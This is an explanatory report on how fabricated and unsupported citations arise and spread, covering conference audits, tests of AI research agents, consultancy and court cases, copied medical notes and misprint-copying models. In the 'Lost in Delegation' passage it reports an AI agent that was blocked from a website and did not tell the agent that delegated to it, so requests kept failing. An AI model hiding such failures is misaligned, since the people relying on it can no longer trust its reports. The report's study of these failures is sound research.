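Citing a paper that does not exist is a much more serious error than giving a wrong page number. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) never got ChatGPT 5 to invent an entire paper when they tried, although its references contained other errors. They expect complete fabrications to disappear as models improve. In their survey of four computing conferences, however, they found no untraceable or substantially reworded titles in the 2021 proceedings, but 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers.

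Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 of the papers' 2.2 million references, and sixteen assistants spent about a month checking these by hand. Just over half were valid, and another fifth pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid and appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07 per cent of those audited.

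Each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76 and 0.98 per cent of papers had an invalid reference. In 2025 the share rose to 1.61 per cent. If the earlier level mostly reflects human carelessness, less than half of the 2025 rate is new.

The most common invalid reference, found in 16 papers, cited a real 2020 paper on a method called AugMix under the wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the wrong title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. The cause was apparently ordinary software, even though Haber's theory of AI contamination also predicts identical errors in papers by unconnected authors. Investigators who find the same error in many documents should therefore check for a common source, such as a citation tool, before attributing it to a shared AI model.

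### Audits that produce their own errors

Estimates for the same conference can differ severalfold. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated references that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, had found in 53 of the 4,841 papers (about 1 per cent) it scanned from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Russinovich and colleagues, which found that about one in twenty papers from NeurIPS and a security conference in 2025 had at least two probable fabrications.

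In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17 per cent of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), puts the fabrication rate at 0.14 per cent, or 13 references out of 9,012. The original software had read references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text damaged valid identifiers, and had counted the damaged ones as evidence of fabrication. It had also extracted no references from 16 papers, which contained nine of the 13 real fabrications.

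İlter reread the references from the authors' source files, recorded failed searches separately from missing works, and checked the doubtful cases by hand. Nine of the thirteen fabrications were what he calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. Two had the correct identifier of a real paper but the wrong authors and an altered title, so a tool that only checks whether the identifier works would pass them.

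Eleven of the thirteen came from just two papers, which is very different from the thin spread that Zhao and colleagues describe. The sample had only 50 papers, so two careless teams could have produced this result. This clustering also means that the published margin of error, 0.08 to 0.25 per cent, is probably too narrow, because the usual formula treats each reference as independent.

Errors in library records can also make correct references look wrong in an audit. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 828 computing-education references whose authors seemed not to match the record of the cited paper. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the digital library's metadata was wrong. After further searches by hand, they confirmed that fabricated references at one conference had increased from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3 per cent of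 papers contained them.

Because fabricated references are rare, most of the references a checking tool flags can be false alarms, which makes its raw count a poor measure of the error rate. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. One tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. If it performed equally well on 1,000 references of which four were fabricated, about the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, it would flag the four along with about 505 good references. Even a tool that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of good references would raise about ten false alarms alongside those four fabrications.

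### Whether the source supports the claim

A reference can pass all these checks and still not support the sentence that cites it. This matters most for deep research agents, AI systems that search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests these reports by splitting each one into single statements and downloading the sources it lists. The researchers then fill in two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The first grid records which sources each statement cites, and the second records which sources support it, as judged by a language model.

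Comparing the grids separates claims that cite the wrong source from claims that no listed source supports. If the invented falls report cites the trial for the price of a sensor, but the price appears instead in a brochure further down the list, the claim has support but the wrong citation. If the price appears in none of the listed sources, the claim is unsupported.

DeepTRACE found that citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent across systems. For Perplexity's research agent, 97.5 per cent of statements had no support in its listed sources, compared with 74.6 per cent for You.com's. The researchers could not open about 15 per cent of the web pages and left them out. In a check of 100 cases, the judging model's verdicts correlated only moderately with human verdicts (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement), so these extreme results may partly reflect the judging model's errors.

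SourceCheckup, an earlier test by Wu and colleagues (2025), found that 50 to 90 per cent of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises the test and adds that even for OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements were unsupported. It also describes work by van Dort and Heuss that helps to explain such results. In the model they studied, the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

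*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. It checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For leading models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and over 80 per cent of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts only 39 to 77 per cent of the time. A reader who only checks that a few links lead to pages on the right subject would therefore miss most of the failures.

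Newer versions did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 54, while GPT-5.2 scored 59 and GPT-5.4 scored 48. Models released since then may have improved, but a higher version number is not enough to show it.

Onweller and colleagues found that models' citations became less reliable with more searching. When they raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the cited pages were still relevant. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine.

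Errors can also enter when several agents divide the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a system in which several agents write research notes, each with its own numbered references, and another agent writes the report. Reference 3 is a different source in each note, so a citation can end up on the wrong claim even if every note was correct.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI models on biomedical questions. Almost all the papers cited by three newer open models existed. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37 per cent fully supported the claim, 47 per cent supported part of it, and 16 per cent led to the wrong paper. A second judge put the last figure at 11 per cent. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support in the full text.

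Human authors also misquote their sources, as Baethge and Jergas's review of medical papers showed.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas, human authors | Any quotation error | 16.9% |
| Baethge and Jergas, human authors | A serious misrepresentation | 8.0% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, research agents | The cited source does not support the statement | 20–60% |
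| SourceCheckup, GPT-4o with search | The cited sources do not support the statement | about 30% |
| Onweller and colleagues, leading models | The page contradicts the facts, omits them or leaves them uncertain | 23–61% |
| *OpenBioRQ*, three open models | The citation leads to the wrong paper | 11–16% |

Most of these rates are well above the human one, but the comparison is rough. Onweller and colleagues, for example, apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which a human checker might not do. The human figures come mainly from journal articles that had passed review, while the AI reports were unedited. AI has also done better in other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 per cent for Claude with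 search, which implies a failure rate for Claude of 6 per cent, within the range of careful human work.

An organisation could measure the errors in its own AI-generated documents by adapting the rules in *CompareDR* (2026). A checker marks each claim as supported by its citation, partly supported, contradicted, not cited, or impossible to judge from the available material. Failure to download a source never counts as a contradiction. The checker separately judges whether the claim is true, using any evidence available, so that support from another source doesn't improve the mark for a bad citation.

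A claim may accurately repeat a web page that is itself unreliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that no current benchmark both traces a claim through its citation to the cited passage and evaluates whether the source is reliable.

### Why long reports nearly always contain an error

A low error rate per claim can still leave few long documents without an error. If each of n claims has the same probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then

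chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If errors are independent, the chance that a report with 200 claims and an error rate of 1 per cent contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. On average, such a report contains two errors.

| Error rate per claim | Report with 20 claims | Report with 200 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 64% | over 99.9% |

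Cutting a report from 200 claims to 20 therefore helps as much as cutting the error rate per claim to a tenth. To have an even chance of containing no errors, a 200-claim report would need an error rate of about 0.35 per cent, far below any rate found in the tests of source support. The same arithmetic helps reconcile SourceCheckup's two results. If 30 per cent of statements lack support, a response with three statements has a 66 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported statement.

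Real errors often cluster, as they did in İlter's survey papers. Suppose that one report in five contains ten errors and the others none. The average is still two errors per report, but 80 per cent of reports have no errors. The 87 per cent figure is therefore too high when errors cluster, so an organisation needs to know both how common errors are and how they are distributed across its documents.

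The calculation also applies to human-written papers. At Baethge and Jergas's rate of 8 per cent, a paper with 50 referenced claims has a 98 per cent chance of seriously misrepresenting at least one source. Containing an error is therefore a poor reason to reject a long document. It makes more sense to ask how many errors it contains and whether any would change a decision.

### Whether a bad reference does any harm

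Some people regard fabricated references as harmless if the findings stand. Citing a nonexistent paper in the introduction to a clinical trial does not make the trial's results less accurate. Topaz told Retraction Watch that journals should correct papers in which one or two fabricated references are incidental, and retract those in which they are central. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, also thinks the response should depend on the citation's role. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical journal editors, would retract any paper with a fabricated reference, because authors take responsibility for everything in it.

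Resnik and Topaz seem right about the trial's own result, but their argument does not apply to every kind of document. A review article's findings come from its sources, and Topaz's team found 57 per cent more fabricated references per review than per paper of other types. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. Most consultancy reports and planning papers assemble other people's evidence, so they resemble a review more than a trial.

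In reply to the harmless-error argument, Ansari points out that citations show later readers that earlier work exists, let them trace a claim, and credit those who did the work. This is a weak objection to the trial's result, which may be sound, but it applies strongly to the rest of the paper. Later authors often borrow a background claim and ignore the main finding, which is how the irrigation figures spread. A fabricated reference that made no difference to the original paper can then become the only apparent evidence for a claim in a later one.

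A fabricated reference is also a warning about the rest of the document, because it shows that nobody opened the source for at least one claim. Of the two papers that contained most of the fabricated references İlter found, one also had the most wrong identifiers in the sample, and the other had the most titles that matched only partly. But 91 per cent of the affected papers in Topaz's audit had only one or two fabricated references, so finding one is a reason to check more claims, not to assume that all of them are false.

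When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98 per cent of the affected papers. Correcting fabricated references would still leave in place AI-generated citations that are real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that these are a bigger problem.

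## Finding where errors are copied inside organisations

Greenberg and Puy and colleagues could follow claims through the literature because scientists cite their sources. Minutes, slide decks, budget papers and patient notes mostly have no references, and few organisations keep an index of which internal documents drew on which. Someone who discovers that the 30 per cent figure in the invented falls report is wrong can still trace it back to the trial, but will find it harder to identify everyone who has used it since.

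The search produces a map in which each document containing the claim is a point, and an arrow runs from one document to another if the second took the claim from the first. If the documents don't cite their sources, the investigator has to infer the arrows, and can use the error to do so. Two authors who had both read the trial would both write 12 per cent, so their agreement would not be evidence of copying. If both write 30 per cent, they probably share a source. Editors of medieval manuscripts also use shared mistakes to work out which copies descend from which.

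| What links the two documents | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A log of somebody pasting or retrieving the text | Direct copying | Very little |
| A long identical passage | Copying | Both authors used a third document or a template |
| The same unusual error | A common origin | Both authors used the same software or AI model |
| The same figure in different words | Perhaps copying | Both authors read the original evidence |

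Dates then show which document the error could have been copied from. A file's date may change when somebody moves or resaves it, so the version history is more reliable.

### Published reports that others reuse

Consultancies publish free reports to attract clients. Journalists, analysts and other consultants quote them, often because the firm is so well known that checking seems unnecessary. One example is KPMG's *Total Experience*, published in October 2025, which includes case studies of companies using AI agents, software that carries out tasks with little supervision. National offices issued nearly identical versions with their own forewords, so the case studies existed in several copies from the start.

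In June 2026 the detection company GPTZero published *Chasing the Hallucinations*, its check of the report's 45 citations. According to GPTZero, only five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 resembled real sources but had false details such as altered titles or wrong authors, and 12 were too vague to match to any source.

GPTZero also compared the 33 identifiable sources with the case studies that cited them. It labelled 12 as supporting the case study, seven as supporting part of it and 14 as not supporting it. The accuracy of a citation was a poor guide to whether the source supported the case study. Only one of the five accurately cited sources gave full support, compared with 11 of the 28 with altered citations.

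Some mismatches were crude. KPMG described AI agents at the East Japan Railway Company, citing a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. It also cited a source about human agents for its example of AI agents at the Dutch telecoms company KPN. Another case study credited the Austrian electricity supplier Verbund with technology from a Swedish start-up it had invested in, and added household features that the source does not describe.

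According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, the Financial Times verified the errors, and UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about them. KPMG took the report down and promised to investigate. Going Concern reported that KPMG told the Financial Times it expects staff to validate content and verify independent sources. The four organisations' objections are good evidence that the case studies were wrong, but they don't show how the errors arose. GPTZero suspects that somebody copied the output of an AI research tool without checking it, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

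GPTZero found that stories about the report in three trade publications and a major Czech newspaper repeated some of its claims. One was that 55 per cent of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG attributed this figure to its own research, but its survey of chief executives from the same month put a very similar measure at 71 per cent. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, so the figure is doubtful but not proven false. GPTZero also published conversations in which ChatGPT and Gemini cited the report.

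An earlier instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* traced a reference in an EY Canada report on loyalty schemes to a blog post on a financial technology site, published six months before the report. The post cited a McKinsey "Loyalty Economics Report (2022)", which does not exist, and the same title appeared in EY's list of sources. GPTZero concluded that EY had copied it from the blog. The almost identical wording nearby makes this likely, but the same AI model could have generated the title for both documents.

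The claim attached to this reference changed each time it was repeated. In the executive summary of EY's *Points of Attack* (2025), the world's loyalty points are worth over $200 billion, and 30 to 50 per cent of them go unused. A few pages later, $200 billion is the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion. Regen, Handa and Galletto combined the two claims in *Reinforce loyalty program safeguards*, the EY web page that promoted the report, where customers hold $200 billion in unredeemed points, of which 30 to 50 per cent go unused. They are also the three people credited in the report, so even its named authors did not notice the contradiction when they reused their own work.

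GPTZero reported that a Canberra Times article had referred to EY's report, and that more than 60 Australian newspapers had carried the article. The article appears to be *Don't click that link* (Mascarenhas, 2026), a story about airline scams. It cites EY for the general points that criminals target loyalty schemes and that thefts can go unnoticed for weeks or months, but repeats none of EY's statistics or invented sources. The Oberon Review printed the same text, as other papers in the group presumably did. The story gave EY's report more standing, but it is weak evidence that the false claims spread.

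The chatbots' answers are stronger evidence. GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long companies take on average to detect loyalty fraud, and all three cited EY's report. The report's executive summary gives an average of 150 to 180 days without citing a source. Anyone who asked could have received an unsupported number attributed to a Big Four firm.

GPTZero also suggested that the report may have circulated in client briefings and internal slide decks. That is plausible, since EY consultants in Canada had used the report to promote their cybersecurity services, according to the International Accounting Bulletin. But nobody has published an example of such a briefing or deck, so a map of how the errors spread should show these documents as places to search rather than as confirmed routes. EY Canada withdrew the report after GPTZero's investigation and said it was reviewing how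 the report came to be published, Information Age reported.

Other large consultancies have had similar trouble. Deloitte replaced a report for the Australian government after an academic, Rudge, noticed that it attributed a nonexistent book to a law professor he knew of. Deloitte said the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025). It refunded part of its fee, and its Canadian firm had to amend a report soon afterwards. GPTZero found invented sources and unsupported claims in four PwC Middle East reports. PwC said it was updating a limited number of citations, according to The Decoder. GPTZero has since reported hallucinations in Accenture publications.

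GPTZero sells the tool it used in these investigations, so it benefits from the publicity when it finds errors. It acknowledges that the tool raises false alarms, since the tool flags any citation it can't verify online. GPTZero's findings about individual sources are fairly reliable because anyone can check them, the Financial Times verified the KPMG and PwC cases, and two firms withdrew their reports. Its claims about which passages AI wrote depend on its own detector, so they deserve more caution. These cases don't show how common the problem is, because GPTZero chose which firms to examine and which results to publish.

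### Official decisions

When an official adopts a false claim in a court order or regulation, people may have to obey the order or regulation whether or not they find its reasoning convincing. The false claim usually enters through a draft. In many American courts, the judge asks the winning side's lawyer to write a proposed order and then signs it, sometimes with few changes.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, decided in June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals reviewed a trial court order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The order refused a woman's request to reopen her divorce, and her former husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted it. When she pointed out the invented cases on appeal, the lawyer's reply cited 11 more authorities that were either invented or irrelevant. The appeal judges thought generative AI had probably produced the filings. They cancelled the order, sent the case back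 and fined the lawyer $2,500.

The map for this case has one arrow from a draft to an order, and perhaps another from a chatbot to the draft. Trial court orders rarely serve as precedents, so the invented cases might never have spread further. But counting copies is a poor measure of harm when one of the copies is a decision. The harm here was considerable because a court had denied a woman's request on the basis of law that did not exist, and the order would have stood if she had not appealed.

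Judges' own staff can introduce errors too. In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley published letters from two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, who had withdrawn faulty rulings that summer. Neals explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity while drafting. Both rulings had gone out before the usual checks.

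Text moves through government in a similar way, from a staff draft or a consultant's report into a minister's plan. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS reported that at least seven sources cited in the US government's *Make America Healthy Again* report did not exist. The Washington Post found that some of the web addresses in the references contained a tag left by ChatGPT. The White House called the errors formatting issues and posted a corrected version. The report was meant to inform a national strategy on children's health. Finding out whether any invented source influenced that strategy would require comparing the two documents claim by claim.

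Also in 2025, CBC News found at least 15 nonexistent sources in a ten-year education plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. One was a film called *Schoolyard Games*, attributed to the National Film Board. The identical reference appears in a University of Victoria style guide, as a made-up example of how to cite a film. An error this unusual is useful to investigators because hardly anyone could produce it independently. It links the plan to the style guide, although it doesn't show whether a person or a language model copied the text.

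### Copied medical records

The best measurements of copying inside organisations come from hospitals, because their software keeps every version of a patient's notes. Clinicians routinely copy the previous day's note and update it, both to save time and to keep details that still matter, such as allergies.

In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022), Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia examined more than 100 million notes on nearly two million patients in one American health system. They found that 50.1 per cent of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. The share rose from 33 per cent in notes from 2015 to 54 per cent in notes from 2020. Of the duplicated text, 54 per cent was copied from the same writer's earlier notes and 46 per cent from someone else's.

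Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017), in *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes*, used software that recorded how each piece of text had entered a note, so they did not have to infer copying from similar wording. The 460 clinicians they studied at a San Francisco hospital had typed only 18 per cent of the text in 23,630 notes and copied 46 per cent. The system had imported the remaining 36 per cent from elsewhere in the record, such as test results. Few other organisations collect this kind of evidence, although a word processor or document store could in principle log it.

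Duplicated text is not necessarily wrong. In *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, Singh and colleagues (2013) examined 190 cases in which doctors had missed or delayed a diagnosis. They found copied notes in 14 cases and judged that copying mistakes had contributed to the error in five of those, or 2.6 per cent of all 190. Copying was therefore a minor cause in this sample, even though it is common. But the study covered only errors that led patients to seek further care, so it would miss a wrong detail that stayed in a record for years without causing harm.

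All of this predates AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians compared 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes with the conversations behind them. They found that 1.47 per cent of the sentences contained a hallucination, and classed 44 per cent of these as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45 per cent of the sentences in the conversations that clinicians thought relevant or otherwise expected to see reflected.

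At that rate, a 30-sentence note has about a 36 per cent chance of containing at least one hallucination, if the errors are independent. These were drafts, and a doctor who reads one straight after the appointment can correct it from memory. Some of the researchers worked for a company that makes such software, and the results depended on the prompts, so another product could do better or worse.

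The recording of a consultation is the most useful evidence for checking a disputed sentence in a clinical note, but it may have been deleted. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, whose scribe used OpenAI's Whisper transcription model, deleted the original audio to protect patients' data. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues had found that about 1 per cent of the Whisper transcripts they tested contained invented phrases or sentences. Without the audio, the next clinician can check the note only against the first doctor's memory.

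These studies measured copying and AI errors separately. To measure how AI errors are copied, a hospital would need to take confirmed errors in AI-written drafts, check which ones remained after the doctor's review, and search the same patients' later notes for those errors. It already has the version histories to do this.

### Errors added by repeated AI editing

An AI system can damage a correct document while revising it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and computer code. David Barry, drawing on the study, compared the process to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person.

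The researchers needed a way to detect damage without a correct answer for every edit, so they used edits that can be undone. In one test, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. A fresh session of the same model then merges the files back together in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. They repeated this with different pairs of edits, ten pairs in all, and scored how much of the original content remained after 20 edits.

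| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Average of the three | 95.1% | 75.2% |

A loss of 19 to 29 per cent over 20 edits averages between 1 and 2 per cent per edit, but the damage did not build up evenly. About 80 per cent of it came from occasional failures in which a single pair of edits lowered the document's score by at least 10 points. With GPT-5.4, 55 per cent of runs had at least one such failure. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the larger problem with the best models was content that remained but was wrong.

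This pattern partly helps people who check edited documents, because comparing each version with the previous one should expose a large failure immediately. Checking only that the document is still the right length would not be enough.

Models did worse on larger documents. GPT-5.4 preserved 91 per cent of documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) but only 60 per cent of those ten times as long. A 60-page report would be longer still. Giving four of the models tools for editing files and running code lowered their scores by about six points on average, though the researchers used only a basic set of tools.

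Barry, in *AI Plays Telephone With Your Workplace Documents*, reported that the best models corrupted 25 per cent of document content but left out that this took 20 edits, so a reader could easily think it took only one. He also quoted an executive who imagined what "a 25% degradation rate" could do to patients' medication records. The study did not test that, and its scores are not error rates for individual facts.

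Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and notes that commercial systems can add verification. Python code lost less than 1 per cent on average. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and progress had been fast, as GPT-4o had preserved only 15 per cent. Newer models probably do better, and an organisation can check by running the same kind of reversible edits on its own documents.

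### When search retrieves earlier AI summaries

Many organisations connect a language model to their document store so that it can search for relevant passages before it answers. This makes the model less likely to invent information. Tay, a librarian who examined academic search tools, found, for example, that they almost never make up a reference. But the documents the model finds inside an organisation may themselves be AI-written and unchecked.

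The care authority's 30 per cent figure could go round as follows.

1. The analyst files the falls report. The search software splits it into short passages and indexes each one, which separates the sentence about sensors from the cover, the reference list and any warning in the introduction.
2. A colleague asks the authority's AI assistant how to reduce falls at night. The software looks for passages that resemble the question. A flat sentence about sensors and night-time falls is a close match, while the trial paper may be missing from the store or use more technical language.
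3. The assistant writes a briefing that gives the 30 per cent figure and cites the falls report. A reviewer who opens the citation finds that the report exists and contains the figure, so the citation passes.
4. The colleague files the briefing, and the software indexes it too.
5. The next person to ask a similar question gets an answer based on both documents, and perhaps on the budget paper and the training manual. Four passages now agree. If the search also finds the trial's 12 per cent, it looks like the odd one out.
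6. When the analyst updates the falls report with the assistant's help, the new edition cites the briefing as further support.

Nobody has to invent anything after the first step, and every citation in the chain is accurate. The loop automates the circular sourcing that sustained the toaster hoax. It can also run faster, since the student behind that hoax had to wait for journalists to repeat his claims.

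Parts of this loop have already occurred in public. Chatbots retrieved the KPMG and EY reports and cited them as sources. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls the results secondary hallucinations. The OECD's incident page *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) carries a summary that states as fact that AI produced KPMG's errors, although the AI Incident Database leaves this unconfirmed. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says it is not an official view, but an assistant that extracts only the claim about AI could lose both warnings.

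Companies also have reasons to make their pages easy for AI systems to find. KPMG describes "generative engine optimization", which means structuring content so that AI systems retrieve and cite it. The technique works equally well for true and false content.

Problems can also arise when one AI agent passes work to another. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), one model asked a second to look up economic growth on the World Bank's website. The site blocked the second model, which did not report the failure, so the first kept sending requests that were blocked too. Instructing models to report failed searches helped only a little. An organisation that relies on such a system should record failed searches as well as the sources listed in the final answer.

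*The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested how agents use outdated notes inherited from another agent. More capable models relied on these notes less, apparently because they compared them with current ones. When there was nothing to compare them with, outdated notes harmed every model's performance. Selecting which notes to pass on was the most reliable remedy. The falls report could have a similar problem. If the trial paper is not in the document store, a better model may still repeat the 30 per cent figure because it has no evidence against it. Adding the paper would allow the model to detect the conflict.

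### A checklist for drawing the map

There are very few direct measurements of these routes inside firms. The consultancy cases came to light because the reports were public, and outsiders can't search the firms' slide decks or client files. Hospitals have measured copying on a large scale, but they have mainly measured copied text, not copied errors. Jackie Swanson of the research firm Gartner told Barry that almost nobody systematically verifies AI output at scale, but she offered no data. An organisation therefore has few outside findings to use and will have to map some of its own errors, which it could do as follows.

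1. Choose an error that somebody has confirmed against the evidence, and write down the wrong version exactly, with any odd wording, invented title or unusual number that came with it.
2. Find the earliest document that contains it. Ask the author where it came from, and save the AI tool's prompts, outputs and recordings before anyone deletes them.
3. Search the document store, shared drives, email attachments, slide decks and databases for the distinctive details, and then for paraphrases. Include scanned files and tables, which ordinary searches often miss.
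4. Check the places that pass text on automatically: templates, standard paragraphs, copied records, and the AI assistant's index and search logs.
5. Ask who received the document outside the organisation, and search public copies, translations and news stories.
6. For every copy, record the date, the exact wording and the evidence for the arrow. Keep suspected recipients on a separate list until somebody finds the claim in their documents.
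7. Mark any copy that led to a decision, such as a payment, a court filing or a change in treatment, and deal with those first.
8. Repeat the exercise for a random selection of confirmed errors, including dull ones. The errors that people remember are usually those that spread, so a map of those alone would make copying look more common than it is.

For each error, the organisation should record how many documents it searched as well as how many copies it found. Finding no copies is fairly reassuring if the search covered 50,000 files, but not if it covered only one team's folder.

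## Estimating how far errors will spread

A map shows where one error has gone, but not how many documents will end up wrong if an organisation carries on as it is. That depends mainly on how often authors take a claim directly from the evidence, and how often they introduce a new mistake when they repeat it. The best data on both come from misprints in scientific reference lists. A misprint such as a wrong page number does little harm, but when several papers share one, it has usually been copied, so researchers can use misprints to measure copying without surveying authors.

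### Counting copied misprints

Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* examines references to twelve famous physics papers. One of these papers had 4,301 citations, and 196 gave a wrong volume, page or year. Those 196 citations contained only 45 different misprints, the most common of which appeared 78 times. If everyone had made their own mistake, there would have been close to 196 different misprints.

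At least 151 of the 196 misprints therefore repeated somebody else's. Simkin and Roychowdhury gave the other 45 authors the benefit of the doubt and assumed that they had consulted the original paper. On that assumption, the evidence-checking rate R, the probability that an author goes to the source instead of copying, is 45/196, or 23 per cent. They then refined the estimate to allow for copies that somebody had misprinted again:

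R ≈ (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D),

where N is the number of citations, T the number with misprints and D the number of distinct misprints. For this paper the formula gives 22 per cent. It assumes a very long history of copying, and computer simulations without that assumption gave 15 per cent. Across the twelve papers the simulated estimates ranged from 10 to 49 per cent, but a single value of about 20 per cent was statistically consistent with all of them. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that authors copy 70 to 90 per cent of citations from other papers' reference lists.

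### Objections to the estimate

Simkin and Roychowdhury claimed in their first report on the subject, *Read before you cite!*, that only about 20 per cent of citers read the original. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, disagreed. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, a mailing-list exchange about one of their later papers, Garfield (2007) pointed out that a researcher may read a paper and later copy its citation details from a review because that is quicker.

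Simkin and Roychowdhury anticipated this objection in their first report. They argued that a reader who has the original has little reason to copy from a less reliable list, and that a reader who had used the faulty reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the misprint. They later accepted that nobody can rigorously prove this. Tay, the librarian who examined academic search tools, still repeats the stronger claim that only about a fifth of citers read what they cite.

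Garfield is right that misprints measure the copying of references, not of claims. A study by Hoerman and Nowicke, which Simkin and Roychowdhury describe, provides a little evidence on claims. Two sociologists had quoted a passage from the philosopher Ortega with three distortions. Of seven later papers that cited the sociologists and quoted the passage, six repeated all three distortions. Seven papers is a very small sample, but the writers who repeated the distortions had copied the substance as well as the reference.

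Some misprints are more likely than others, so two authors could make the same one by chance. *Read before you cite!* dismissed this possibility on the grounds that there are 10,000 ways to get one digit of a four-digit page number wrong. In fact there are only 36 (nine wrong digits in each of four positions). Quentin Burrell, another participant in the exchange with Garfield, complained of "elementary, yet crucial, arithmetic mistakes" without identifying them, and this may be one of them.

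The later reply is much better. A typical reference has more than fifty likely misprints, such as a dropped digit or two swapped digits. If each had a one in fifty chance, any one of them should account for about four of the 196 mistakes, but one accounted for 78. Liang and Zhong (2023), in *Dissemination network of referencing errors*, avoided the problem by studying only references with both the volume and the first page wrong. Two authors are extremely unlikely to make the same double error independently, yet some double errors recurred in references to the world's two most cited papers. Liang and Zhong found that authors had copied these errors both from papers they cited and from papers they did not cite, and that some repeats were in papers that shared an author.

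Garfield also blamed the index, which groups variants of a reference under one heading and can make correct citations look misprinted. Simkin and Roychowdhury had already checked 88 of the supposed misprints against the original articles and found that 16 (18 per cent) were correct, which they called tolerable noise. They also found that 39 repeats in the sample of 196 came from papers that shared an author, so one careless person could have caused several. Removing those 39, and assuming that 18 per cent of the remaining misprints were database errors, all of them repeats, would raise the simple estimate of R from 23 to about 35 per cent, which would still mean that most authors copied.

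Surveys produce lower figures. In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), only 11 per cent of researchers said they cited papers copied from another reference list. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers, 41.5 per cent admitted pasting in reference entries without checking them, and 17.3 per cent of those who used AI admitted citing papers that it suggested and they had not read. People tend to under-report bad habits, so the true rates are probably higher.

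The misprint estimate may not describe authors today, because Simkin and Roychowdhury collected their data in 2002 and 2003. About 73 per cent of respondents to Xu and colleagues' survey now get references from Google Scholar's "cite" button, and only 5 per cent copy them from other papers. A misprint that many authors share may now come from a common tool, as the wrong AugMix title apparently did.

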